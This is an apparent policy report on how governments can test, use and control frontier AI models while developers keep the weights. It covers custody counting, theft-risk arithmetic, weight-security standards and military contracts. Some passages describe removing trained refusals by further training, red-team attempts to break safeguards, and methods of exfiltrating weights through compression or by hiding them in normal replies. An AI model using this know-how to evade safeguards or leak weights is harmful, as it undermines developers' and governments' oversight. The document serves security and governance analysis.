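# How governments can test and oversee frontier AI models without holding the weights

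## Model weights, who holds them, and what governments want

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them, mostly keep their best models on servers they control, and sell access over the internet. Governments take an interest because a model that can find flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, and because officials have similar worries about models helping with biological and chemical weapons. Since 2023 the United Kingdom and the United States have run public bodies that test these models, often before their public release. A recurring question is whether a government needs its own copy of a model, or whether it can test the model, use it and if necessary stop it while the developer keeps the only copy.

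### What the weights are

A copy of a model is, in practice, a copy of its weights. A large language model is a long calculation that turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and ends with a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They begin as random values. During training, software runs the calculation on vast amounts of text, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Later rounds of training adjust them again to make the answers more useful and to make the model refuse certain requests. Engineers write the code for the calculation, and its general design is widely known, but the weights come from training, and an outsider who wanted the same ones would have to repeat it.

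Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers seldom publish how many weights their best closed models have, but a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A model several times that size would need a few drives. Training can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, but the resulting weights can be copied in hours. Anyone with a copy still needs some working code and a server with enough memory to run the model. However, cloud companies rent out suitable servers, and an organisation capable of stealing a frontier model would probably find running it easier than stealing it.

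### Using a model and having it

Almost everyone who uses a frontier model does so without access to the weights. Outside software usually sends requests to a model on the developer's servers through an API (application programming interface). The developer's system checks which account sent the request, may screen the text for forbidden subjects, runs the model, may screen the answer as well, and returns the result. It can also keep a record. Only the request and the answer pass between the user and the developer, so the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can close an account, tighten a filter or replace the model overnight.

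Someone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's account checks, filters and records, because these are separate software on the developer's machines. The copy does include the model's refusals, which were trained into the weights, but further training can remove them.

Structured access means that a developer lets outsiders use or study a model through controlled channels but keeps the weights. The term comes from *Structured Access*, a chapter by Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford (Shevlane, 2022). At the time, AI researchers discussed the release of risky work in terms of "publication norms", asking which information to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane objected that a model is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share a file of weights, but they can also run it on the right computer to write the conclusion of an essay.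 A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the information.

Shevlane argued that withholding bits of information works badly for software, because no amount of disclosure allows the beneficial uses but not the harmful ones. The chapter's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft released without the last piece of code needed to get text out of it, because its makers worried about offensive output. Users then had either a chatbot that produced nothing or, if they found a substitute for the missing code online, a fully working one. Shevlane also argued that the discloser cannot take information back once its dangers become clear, and that recipients can pass it on to others.

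Structured access therefore needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use a model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction keep users from escaping those limits by altering the model or building another like it. Use controls can be technical or administrative. A developer that does not want its model diagnosing patients can remove medical text from the training data, or it can vet applicants and reject anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI let approved users reach only through a web interface and an API, for both commercial and safety reasons. Developers can also try to restrict copies that run on users' own hardware, but Shevlane much preferred keeping models in the cloud, where users have no file to tamper with and the developer can later withdraw a capability that turns out to be unsafe.

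The chapter is mainly about customers who might misuse a model. A government tester differs from them because it wants to see the capabilities that use controls hide. It may also have doubts about the developer, and an ordinary API account does little to settle them, since the developer chooses which model answers and can read the questions. Testers can be given more access, ranging from outputs alone to everything inside the model. Shevlane suggested that outside researchers could study the internals of a private model without receiving a copy of it. Some critics complain that structured access concentrates power in technology companies. Shevlane replied that other bodies could take over the decisions about access, or governments could regulate them.

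### Who counts as a custodian

Encryption, cloud hosting and contracts can make it hard to say whether a government has taken a copy of a model's weights. A useful term here is "custodian", meaning any organisation able to obtain a readable copy. An organisation whose administrators could decrypt the file now is a custodian, even if none of them has ever done so and a contract forbids it.

Owning a model is separate from being a custodian of its weights. A cloud company that runs a developer's model may own no part of it and still be a custodian, if its staff can read the machines' memory. A ministry might pay for a model and own it outright, but leave the only readable copy with the contractor that trained it. An organisation that has stolen the weights is a custodian with no rights to them.

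Well-encrypted weights are useless without the key, so an agency that stores the encrypted file is not a custodian unless it can also get the key. The weights are harder to protect while the model runs, because a processor ordinarily has to work on decrypted weights. Hardware enclaves, protected parts of a processor that hide data from the machine's own operator, are designed to protect the weights during that time.

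Permission to use a model is also separate from custody of its weights. A hospital with an API account can query a model, but it is not a custodian because it doesn't hold the weights. A firm that keeps a readable backup of the weights for the developer is a custodian, even if it has no right to run the model.

### The British and American testing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of an April 2023 taskforce. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety that November. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) lists it as the first government-backed body of its kind in the world. It took its present name on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* linked the change to a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks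 and crime, with bias and freedom of speech outside the remit. AISI is a research organisation that tests models before and after release, works on ways to reduce the risks, and informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries. It reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Responsibility for it passed to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

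Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. In September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the centre became CAISSI (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as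 ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, 2026). The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are nearly word for word the same, with "SI" in place of "AI". Its earlier agreements and assessments still carry the name CAISI.

Despite the word "unclassified" in that mandate, CAISI can now test some models in classified environments. It renegotiated its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and the new terms allow such tests on models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. CAISI is a small office for such sensitive work. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In November 2026 the centre had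 no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and was reporting informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

### What governments ask for

Governments want to know what frontier models can do, to use the models themselves, and to have some way to stop a model or get its developer to change it. Testing serves the first of these aims and is the most visible part of what governments want from developers.

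The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name, sets out the case for governments knowing what models can do. A tester without a commercial stake can check companies' claims about the safety of their own products. Governments get some warning of new capabilities and can prepare. A state body can also bring national-security expertise that private evaluators lack. However, the institute thought the science was too young for a test to certify a model as safe. One difficulty is that users can get more out of a model than its makers or testers managed to, by wording requests cleverly, connecting it to other software or training it further. To find the limits of a model's capabilities, a tester has to try the same things, and the institute's own methods include extra training on particular tasks and attempts to break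 safeguards. How much of this a tester can do depends on the access the developer gives.

Governments want to use the models largely because of the same cyber capabilities that make officials nervous. A defender who can search government systems for flaws with the best available model may find and repair them before an attacker does. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) covers both demands. It provides for federal access to the most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and for help in bringing such models to agencies and to operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals. But users and testers need different things. A hospital wants a reliable service that keeps its patients' data private, and has no reason to see a model with its safeguards off. An intelligence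 agency may want a model that runs on a network with no link to the developer.

Stopping or changing a model can be as mild as testers finding a way around its safeguards and telling the developer, which repairs them before release. It can also mean a government forbidding the release or having the model withdrawn. Knowledge alone does not give a government that power, and the executive order expressly creates no mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The reach of a government's order also depends on where the copies are, which follows from Shevlane's point about taking things back. While a model runs only on the developer's servers, an order to the developer can reach every user at once. Once copies have gone elsewhere, such an order does not affect them.

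Governments also want to keep frontier weights away from rival states. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed protecting American AI from adversaries among CAISI's five areas of focus, and the executive order attaches cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements to the government's own early access. This goal conflicts with any request for a government copy, since a rival could steal the weights from any new holder.

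Anyone designing or judging an arrangement that leaves the weights with the developer should therefore begin by counting the parties that already hold them, then identify which of the government's purposes require a copy. For the other purposes, the developer and the government have to agree how deep the access goes and protect it against thieves and against snooping by either side. They then have to give it enough legal force to survive if either side changes its mind.

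## Counting a model's custodians and the risk of adding one

A count of custodians starts with the places where the weights are stored, because a list of contracts will miss some copies. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research institute RAND (2024) named five settings that need protection: training, research on the finished model, the developer's internal use of it, the public API, and "on-premises" deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model itself. For each setting, the person counting asks which machines hold the weights, who runs those machines and who can get the key. The same questions apply to backups and forgotten research copies. RAND grades security from SL1 to SL5 according to how capable an attacker the system should stop. SL2 still allows for untracked copies on the developer's internal network, so a developer below SL3 may not know how many custodians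 its model has. At SL3 the weights stay in a few centrally managed locations, and staff cannot simply make another copy.

The list of custodians can at least be short. A later RAND report pointed out that developers can keep weights on a few secured servers, whereas know-how about training spreads through code, documents and conversation.

### Developers, cloud companies and holders of ciphertext

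The developer always counts as one custodian, but its chance of losing the weights depends partly on how many employees can access them. Some of RAND's interviewees insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts the number of authorised people to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A developer can avoid part of the problem by letting staff work on the model through software that never gives them the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes such interfaces to limit how many people can access the weights on their own.

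Cloud companies are harder to classify, because they can read the weights of the models they run unless the hardware prevents it. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, started a detailed public debate about whether it does. Anthropic's model Claude was then running in many Amazon and Google data centres, and Microsoft had just started hosting it too. Habryka argued that a developer's security is no better than that of its compute providers, and that a team backed by a senior executive at one of them could get enough physical access to extract the weights.

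Anthropic says the security controls in ASL-3, a tier of its safety policy, aim to prevent the theft of weights. It had promised that they would protect Claude against corporate espionage teams, but excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people with access to systems that process the weights. Habryka estimated that there were 50 to 100 such insiders if only Anthropic's own staff counted, and 2,000 to 3,000 if the cloud companies' staff did too. Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, replied that the ASL-3 protections extended to the cloud deployments. Another employee doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access, and Habryka answered that someone could steal the weights without it.

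One commenter brought up Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed to stop even its most senior staff from reading customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka still thought that a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware would get at the data. Nobody in the exchange produced a test that settled the matter. A cautious count includes a cloud company as a custodian until someone shows that its machines keep out even staff who can physically open them.

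A party that claims to hold only ciphertext, the encrypted file, should have to prove it with more than a contract. The claim is false if its administrators can fetch the key, restore it from a backup or change the software that does the decrypting. It is also false if the model ever runs on the party's machines with the weights exposed in memory. A company that stores the file and manages the keys is a custodian, even if different departments do the work. If several parties each hold part of a key, none is a custodian alone, but any group large enough to use the key is.

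### The chance of at least one theft

Suppose that each custodian has the same chance, p, of losing the weights to a thief in a given year, and that the custodians' failures are independent. One custodian keeps the weights safe with probability 1 − p, and all n of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one theft is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 2% a year, the results are:

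| Custodians | Chance of a theft in one year | Chance of a theft within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 16.6% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 26.1% |

Three custodians might be a developer and two cloud companies. Adding a national laboratory and an intelligence agency would make five. The 2% is illustrative. In 2024 RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked, which is too few to give a reliable annual rate. The formula is more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting thefts.

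If the existing custodians have a combined chance P of losing the weights, a new custodian with its own chance q adds q × (1 − P) to the total risk. For example, three custodians at 2% each have a combined chance of 5.9%, and a fourth at 2% adds about 1.9 percentage points. If the first three already had a 50% chance of losing the weights, the fourth would add only one point, so someone who believes that rival states probably have the weights already should worry less about a government copy. But a new custodian never lowers the total risk, however well it guards its copy, because a thief can still try to steal the existing ones.

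How long a custodian holds a copy matters as much as how many custodians there are. If the risk is a steady 2% a year, a copy that exists for 30 days carries a risk of about 0.17%. A short loan is therefore much safer than a permanent copy, provided that the borrower deletes the file and that transferring it is not the most dangerous step.

### Unequal and connected custodians

Real custodians differ in risk, so the general formula for the chance of at least one theft multiplies together each one's chance of keeping the weights safe and subtracts the result from one. If a developer and a cloud company each have a 1% chance of theft in a year and a contractor has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one theft that year is 11.8%. Halving the developer's risk, which may be very expensive, lowers the total to 11.3%, while halving the contractor's lowers it to 6.9%. RAND makes the same point,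 that thieves can steal weights from a less secure extra copy even when security everywhere else is comprehensive. The formula leaves out that thieves can also look for the weakest custodian and concentrate on it.

It is less safe to assume that custodians' risks are independent, because custodians often buy the same chips, rent from the same cloud companies and run the same software. Suppose that a flaw in some shared product has a 1% chance each year of exposing every copy at once, and that each custodian also has a separate 1% risk of its own. Each custodian's total risk is still about 2%, but the chance of at least one theft among five is 5.9%, compared with 9.6% if the risks were independent. When each custodian's total risk stays the same, simultaneous failures mean fewer years with a theft.

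A flaw shared by several custodians is worth more to an attacker. RAND notes that states and other large organisations will invest heavily in finding flaws in widely used software, because they can use one flaw against many targets with little extra effort. Each custodian's risk may therefore rise as more of them share a supplier. One theft can also lead to another. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a breach at one partner can cascade through a network of organisations that share data. Its example is Silk Typhoon, a group linked to China that has used stolen API keys and compromised cloud accounts to reach high-value targets.

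Shared flaws do the most damage when a thief must get through two barriers in a row. If two encryption devices each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in ten thousand. If both come from one manufacturer and have the same fault, that chance rises back towards 1%. With separate copies, a thief needs only one, so independent flaws make theft more likely than a shared flaw does.

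### What a competent custodian must do

RAND's top security level, SL5, describes a system that could plausibly stop most of the highest-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 RAND thought nobody could yet achieve it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators, has since drafted requirements for it. The preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, because the group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

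The draft puts a developer's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, smaller air-gapped subnetworks called weight enclaves contain the machines with direct access to the weights. (These are groups of machines in one building, not the hardware enclaves inside processors.) No network link may join two weight enclaves directly. Only software that has passed testing and is cryptographically signed may run inside, and the draft bans interactive coding there, so researchers cannot experiment at a terminal. An outside tester who wanted to examine the model's internals would have to submit code for approval too.

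The draft also requires at least two vetted people to be present in the secure rooms and two approvals for sensitive operations on the weights. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, and shielded racks stop the machines' radio emissions from leaking information. For encrypted links between sites on the wider network, the draft calls for at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, to guard against a shared fault.

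The chips are a weak point. Thiergart and colleagues want AI processors that can block access by the host computer and resist physical tampering, but they note that commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks. This is another reason to keep counting cloud companies as custodians for now.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The draft's last defence is a hardware limit on how much data can leave a weight enclave. It works even if nobody notices the thief, because weights are so much larger than the answers, scores and summaries that people legitimately need to export. Thiergart and colleagues list the right threshold as an open question. RAND had earlier suggested letting authorised users run any code on a server holding the weights, as long as the server's total output each year stayed below, for example, 1% of the weights' size. One of RAND's sample limits was 400 kilobytes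 an hour.

A one-terabyte file contains a trillion bytes, so at 400,000 bytes an hour it would take about 285 years to remove. RAND also suggested allowing each approved researcher one gigabyte a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to remove the file, but a thief who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months, so the limit that matters is the total for the whole enclave.

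Thieves can also compress the weights before sending them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimated that attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality if they put effort into restoring the model afterwards. Compressed a hundredfold, the weights would take less than three years to send instead of 285, or six days instead of 20 months. RAND advised assuming that weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they look, but the paper's upper estimate suggests assuming a much larger reduction.

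A public service cannot limit outgoing data so tightly, because it has to send answers to its customers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, calculated that an intruder could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in roughly a day by hiding it in ordinary replies, if the service had about a terabyte of daily traffic. Checking those replies against what the model should have produced could extend this to more than 200 days. The delay gives the developer time to find the intruder, and a stolen model loses value as newer ones appear.

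RAND's experts disagreed about output limits too. Some called them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. Who is right probably depends on how the copy is used. A government team that only ran tests would mainly need to take out results, so it could manage with a small allowance, but a copy that served several agencies all day would need a far larger one. Network limits also don't stop someone from walking out with a drive, so the guards and the two-person rule still matter.

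### A government as custodian

Governments have some advantages as custodians. They can investigate job applicants more deeply than a company can, they have counterintelligence services, and they already run air-gapped networks for classified work. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is inherently limited and ask whether SL5 is possible without government help. They also note that the strongest American encryption devices, certified by the National Security Agency, are available only to the government and its contractors.

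CSIS adds that keeping models at US national laboratories may deter some attackers. Los Alamos, for example, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on a supercomputer called Venado. An intruder looking for commercial secrets there might appear to be spying on nuclear weapons, and the United States might retaliate more harshly than it would for a theft from a company. CSIS also warns that, for the same reason, a limited intrusion could set off a serious confrontation between states.

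But the same mixture makes the laboratories more attractive targets, because one successful intrusion could yield both AI secrets and information close to the nuclear programme. CSIS points out that air-gapped systems can be attacked, and that the unclassified systems around them are more exposed. Data often passes through staging areas and shared cloud tools before it reaches a closed network. Each new partner adds another way in. A security clearance does not guarantee loyalty either. RAND's notes on human spying include Ana Montes, a US defence intelligence analyst who worked for Cuba, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow.

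Giving one agency a copy would also set a precedent that agencies with similar missions and allied governments could cite when asking for their own. Three agencies, each with a 2% annual risk, would add more than five percentage points a year to the risk from a developer and two cloud companies. Each agency might have good reasons for its request and excellent security, but someone has to add up the risks, and an agency looking only at its own copy has little reason to do so.

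A government copy could reduce the total risk if it replaced a riskier one. In the earlier example, replacing the contractor, which had a 10% yearly risk, with an agency that had a 1% risk would lower the yearly total from 11.8% to 3%. Most requests would add a copy, though, because the developer still needs its own to serve customers and train the next model.

Governments can use much of what makes them good custodians to help a developer protect the copy it already has. They can vet the developer's staff under classified contracts, warn it about spies and supply better encryption equipment. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme of this kind, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. A government that mainly fears theft by a rival state would do better to help the developer in these ways than to hold its own copy.

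## Sorting government purposes by whether they need a copy

An agency that asks for a model's weights has some job in mind, and the job often needs less than the weights. The agency may want answers on a secret network, a version that refuses fewer requests, or an assurance that nobody will switch the service off. Five questions help to tell these needs apart from a need for a copy:

- Isolation: must the model run where no outside link is allowed?
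- Private inputs: must the developer not see the inputs?
- Secret training: must the weights be altered with secret data?
- Continuity: must the service survive the developer's refusal or failure?
- Independent study: must the government be able to study the internals alone?

If all five answers are no, the agency can use the model through an API like any other customer. If any answer is yes, it needs a stronger arrangement, but there are usually several it can try before resorting to a copy that the government can read.

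### What a yes commits the government to

If the model must run with no outside link, somebody has to put a copy of the weights inside the isolated network, but the government does not need to be able to read that copy. The developer can run it there with its own security-cleared staff, usually on a cloud company's servers, and sell the agency use of the model much as it would over the internet. Google's version of its cloud with no outside connection was already cleared for secret data in July 2025, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet*. A developer-run classified service still creates another site to guard, and it adds another custodian if the people running the site gain access to the weights that they did not have before.

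Agencies with secrets will usually want to hide their inputs from the developer, either from the whole company or from everyone except a few employees with clearances. If cleared employees may see the inputs, a classified service run by the developer is enough. If nobody at the company may see them, the model could run in a hardware enclave, which would prevent the agency from reading the weights and the developer from reading the requests. The developer would then be unable to detect misuse unless it put its filters inside the enclave.

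A model can use classified documents without being trained on them. Ordinary software can find the relevant documents and add them to each request, which leaves the weights unchanged. An agency has a reason to train the model on the documents only if this works badly.

When the purpose is continuity, the agency has to say how long it can wait if service is interrupted and whether a rival company's model would do. An office that drafts reports can wait a week. A headquarters under attack needs a model immediately but may accept another company's.

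Government researchers can study a model's internals by sending code to the developer's machines and getting the results back. They need to work without the developer only if they think it would tamper with the model or learn too much from their code. Attestation, a chip's signed record of the software it is running, can partly address the worry about tampering.

An agency can also keep a full copy of an older or smaller model. A thief would gain less from stealing it, and would gain nothing if the developer has already published the weights, as NVIDIA does with its Nemotron models. This only helps when the agency doesn't need the best model available.

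### Nine purposes

The table applies the questions to nine purposes.

| Purpose | Questions answered yes | What would do | Does the government need a readable copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability assessment | Private inputs, for secret tests | API; a classified service or enclave for secret tests | No |
| Cyber defence | Private inputs, for secret systems | API; a classified service for secret systems | No |
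| Intelligence analysis | Isolation, private inputs | Developer-run classified service, or an enclave if no company employee may see the inputs | No |
| Nuclear stockpile research | Isolation, private inputs | Developer-run classified service, or an older model | Of an older model at most |
| Offensive cyber operations | Isolation, private inputs, continuity | Classified service or enclave, with a version that refuses less | Only if no developer will supply that version |
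| Weapons working without a link | Isolation, continuity | A small model on the weapon | Of the small model only |
| Training on classified data | Isolation, private inputs, secret training | Classified site run by the developer's cleared staff | No, but a new copy must exist |
| Forensic study after an incident | Independent study, sometimes | Records of use and a preserved version at the developer, or an enclave | Rarely, and for a short time |
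| Emergency reserve copy | Continuity | An encrypted copy with divided keys | Only once the emergency begins |

Capability assessment requires a version of the newest model with reduced safeguards, which the developer can offer through a private API. But test questions about nuclear materials or undisclosed software flaws may be classified, and asking them on the developer's ordinary servers would reveal them. A classified service or an enclave is enough for those questions.

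In cyber defence, most government bodies are protecting the same commercial software as everyone else, so the developer learns little from seeing it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would approve every verified government body to use its Daybreak Blue model, which helps defenders find flaws in software, at half the commercial price. The agreement runs for 27 months, which gives agencies some protection against suddenly losing access. A list of flaws in the code of a weapons system or an intelligence network would be valuable to an enemy, so work on that code belongs on a classified service. An older model could help with this work, but it might miss flaws that an attacker with a newer model would find.

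Intelligence analysts need isolation and usually want to hide their questions, since a question can reveal whom they are watching. A classified service run by companies can meet both needs if the agency accepts cleared company staff. Such services already exist. Fortune (2026) reported that Palantir, a data analytics company, and Amazon Web Services had run the secure software and the cloud that hosted a model for intelligence users, under a 2024 deal. An agency that trusts no company employee with its questions would need an enclave. A full copy would also hide the questions, but it would give the agency far more than it needs to keep them private.

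The case for a copy is no stronger for nuclear stockpile research, although Los Alamos already has OpenAI models installed on its own supercomputer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) planned to move the supercomputer to a classified network and share it with the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. A laboratory that insists on its own copy should ask for an older model. Much of this research takes years, and no opponent is racing to finish the same calculation first, so a model a year or two behind the best may be good enough.

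Offensive cyber operations come closest to requiring a government to hold a copy of the weights. Operators must hide their targets and may need to act immediately, and an ordinary model will refuse many of their requests. But they can plan on a classified service or in an enclave, and a developer can provide a version that refuses less without handing over the weights. The software they place on an enemy's network can be small and does not need to contain a frontier model. The case for a copy therefore depends on whether any capable developer is willing to support these operations.

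There is little public evidence about this use. HigherGov (2025), a database of government contracts, lists an agreement between OpenAI and US Cyber Command for "AI Platform Training", worth up to $3.5 million over a year. The title could mean teaching staff to use a platform, and nothing in the entry indicates a transfer of weights. The writer Jack Poulson attributed the lack of reporting on the agreement partly to its legal form. It is an "other transaction agreement", a flexible contract that is not covered by ordinary federal purchasing rules and does not have to appear on the government's main spending website.

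A weapon that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio cannot rely on an API, so it must carry its model. Most weapons cannot carry a frontier model. Holding a two-terabyte model in memory takes something like ten large AI processors, each drawing around a kilowatt, which is more than a small drone can lift or power. The enemy might also recover the weights from a wreck. Such weapons use small models built for the task, which the armed forces can own outright. A ship or a field headquarters has room for a server and could carry a larger model in an enclave, though an enemy might capture that as well.

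Training on classified data does require a new copy of the weights. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing such training with AI companies. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, a copy of a model would be combined with classified data in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it. The Pentagon planned to try the method on unclassified data first. The reason for the training, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, is that a model trained on secret records could give more accurate answers about situations resembling past events that never became public.

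The trained weights would then be secret too, because models can repeat passages from their training data. The developer could not take them back to its commercial servers. But its cleared staff could run the site and hold the keys, so the agency could own the secrets without being able to read the weights. Engineers can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on file, which the agency could keep. Either way, somebody has to repeat the training when a better model arrives, and frontier models now go out of date within months.

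After an incident, investigators need records before they need weights. In 2026 an American air strike on the first day of the Iran war killed 120 schoolchildren. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part, he said he did not know. To find out, an investigator would need to know who used the model, what they entered, what it returned and what an officer did next. Most of that evidence would be in military systems, and a copy of the weights would not contain it.

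The weights matter when investigators want to replay the requests or find out why the model answered as it did. They need the exact version that was in use, which the developer may have replaced. The developer can preserve that version and record its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If the developer is under suspicion, investigators could work on the preserved version in an enclave or at a neutral site. A readable copy makes sense only if neither option is possible, and only until the investigation ends.

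An emergency reserve is a copy by definition, but with a divided key it can stay encrypted until the emergency. The reserve also needs servers, working code and people who have practised starting it, and somebody must update it as the model changes. Without these, an agency might decrypt the file in a crisis and find that it cannot run the model.

### What the military has asked for

The contracts that have become public deal mostly with access and expertise. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). OpenAI had already announced its contract, the company's first under a new government programme, and gave examples such as health care for service members, procurement data and cyber defence. The contracts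 had a wider purpose. In more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage" and support decisions across the armed forces.

Under all four contracts, the companies would provide their best models, brief officials on how well the models worked, and forecast the risks of future models. In return, they could receive test data for military tasks and briefings on missions, threats and plans. An amendment of 27 February 2026 to OpenAI's contract added company engineers who could work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. It also contained a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents released for Google and xAI.

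The newspaper's account of these records mentions no demand for the weights. This is weak evidence, because the government also redacted descriptions of later deliverables, but the readable parts are consistent with a customer who wants a service and engineers to help run it. An agency with its own copy of the weights would need those engineers just as much.

One document does show the Pentagon asking for a different model. It describes "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security use that have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026) that the document was a draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract left it out. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon later said that the phrase appeared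 in none of its active contracts with OpenAI. The February amendment has a section with the same heading, but its text is blacked out.

Whichever account is right, the clause asked for a change in the model's behaviour, which a developer can make on its own servers. The Pentagon has asked for the same thing more generally. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes a January memo from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that gave the department 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. The memo also called for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military work. A copy of the weights would not fully meet that demand, because it would still contain the model's trained refusals.

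OpenAI says it agreed to lawful use while keeping technical control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, describes a service that runs only in the cloud. The company operates and updates the filters, and its cleared staff take part. It would not supply "guardrails off" models or put its models on edge devices, such as drones that run the model on board. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. By this account, the Pentagon accepted classified use without holding the weights. Tillipman points out an unsettled conflict, though, because OpenAI's filters might block a use that the contract's lawful-use clause allows.

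The military has also begun to use models adapted to its work. On 31 August 2026, xAI's Grok and a version of ChatGPT called ChatGPT Mil joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for more than three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that all three had approval for sensitive but unclassified data. ChatGPT Mil helps with planning, policy, logistics and administration. The Pentagon says it is tailored to soldiers' needs, which could mean retrained weights or only different instructions and software around the usual model. Neither would require the Pentagon to hold the weights.

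Some users want better software more than control of the model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports an official's claim that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. A copy of the weights would not fix GenAI.mil's lack of an API or email connection, or the official's inability to build agents on it.

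### Whether a vendor can decide in wartime

The best argument for custody is that a state cannot let a company decide whether its army's tools work during a war. A government answers to its citizens for how it fights, and a vendor that can withdraw a model during an operation has some control over that operation without having been given the authority. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, drew this lesson from the department's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes him as saying that the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private company". *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders realising how indispensable Anthropic had become and that they might lose access to its model.

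This could happen even if the vendor objects to nothing, because it might go bankrupt or an enemy might destroy its data centres. Contracts offer limited protection, since a court may take months to rule, by which time the battle is over. Toh and Mullins add that a military that rents its models has little ability to oversee them, even when they guide decisions about whom to strike. An agency with its own copy, servers and engineers could keep running the model through all of these disruptions.

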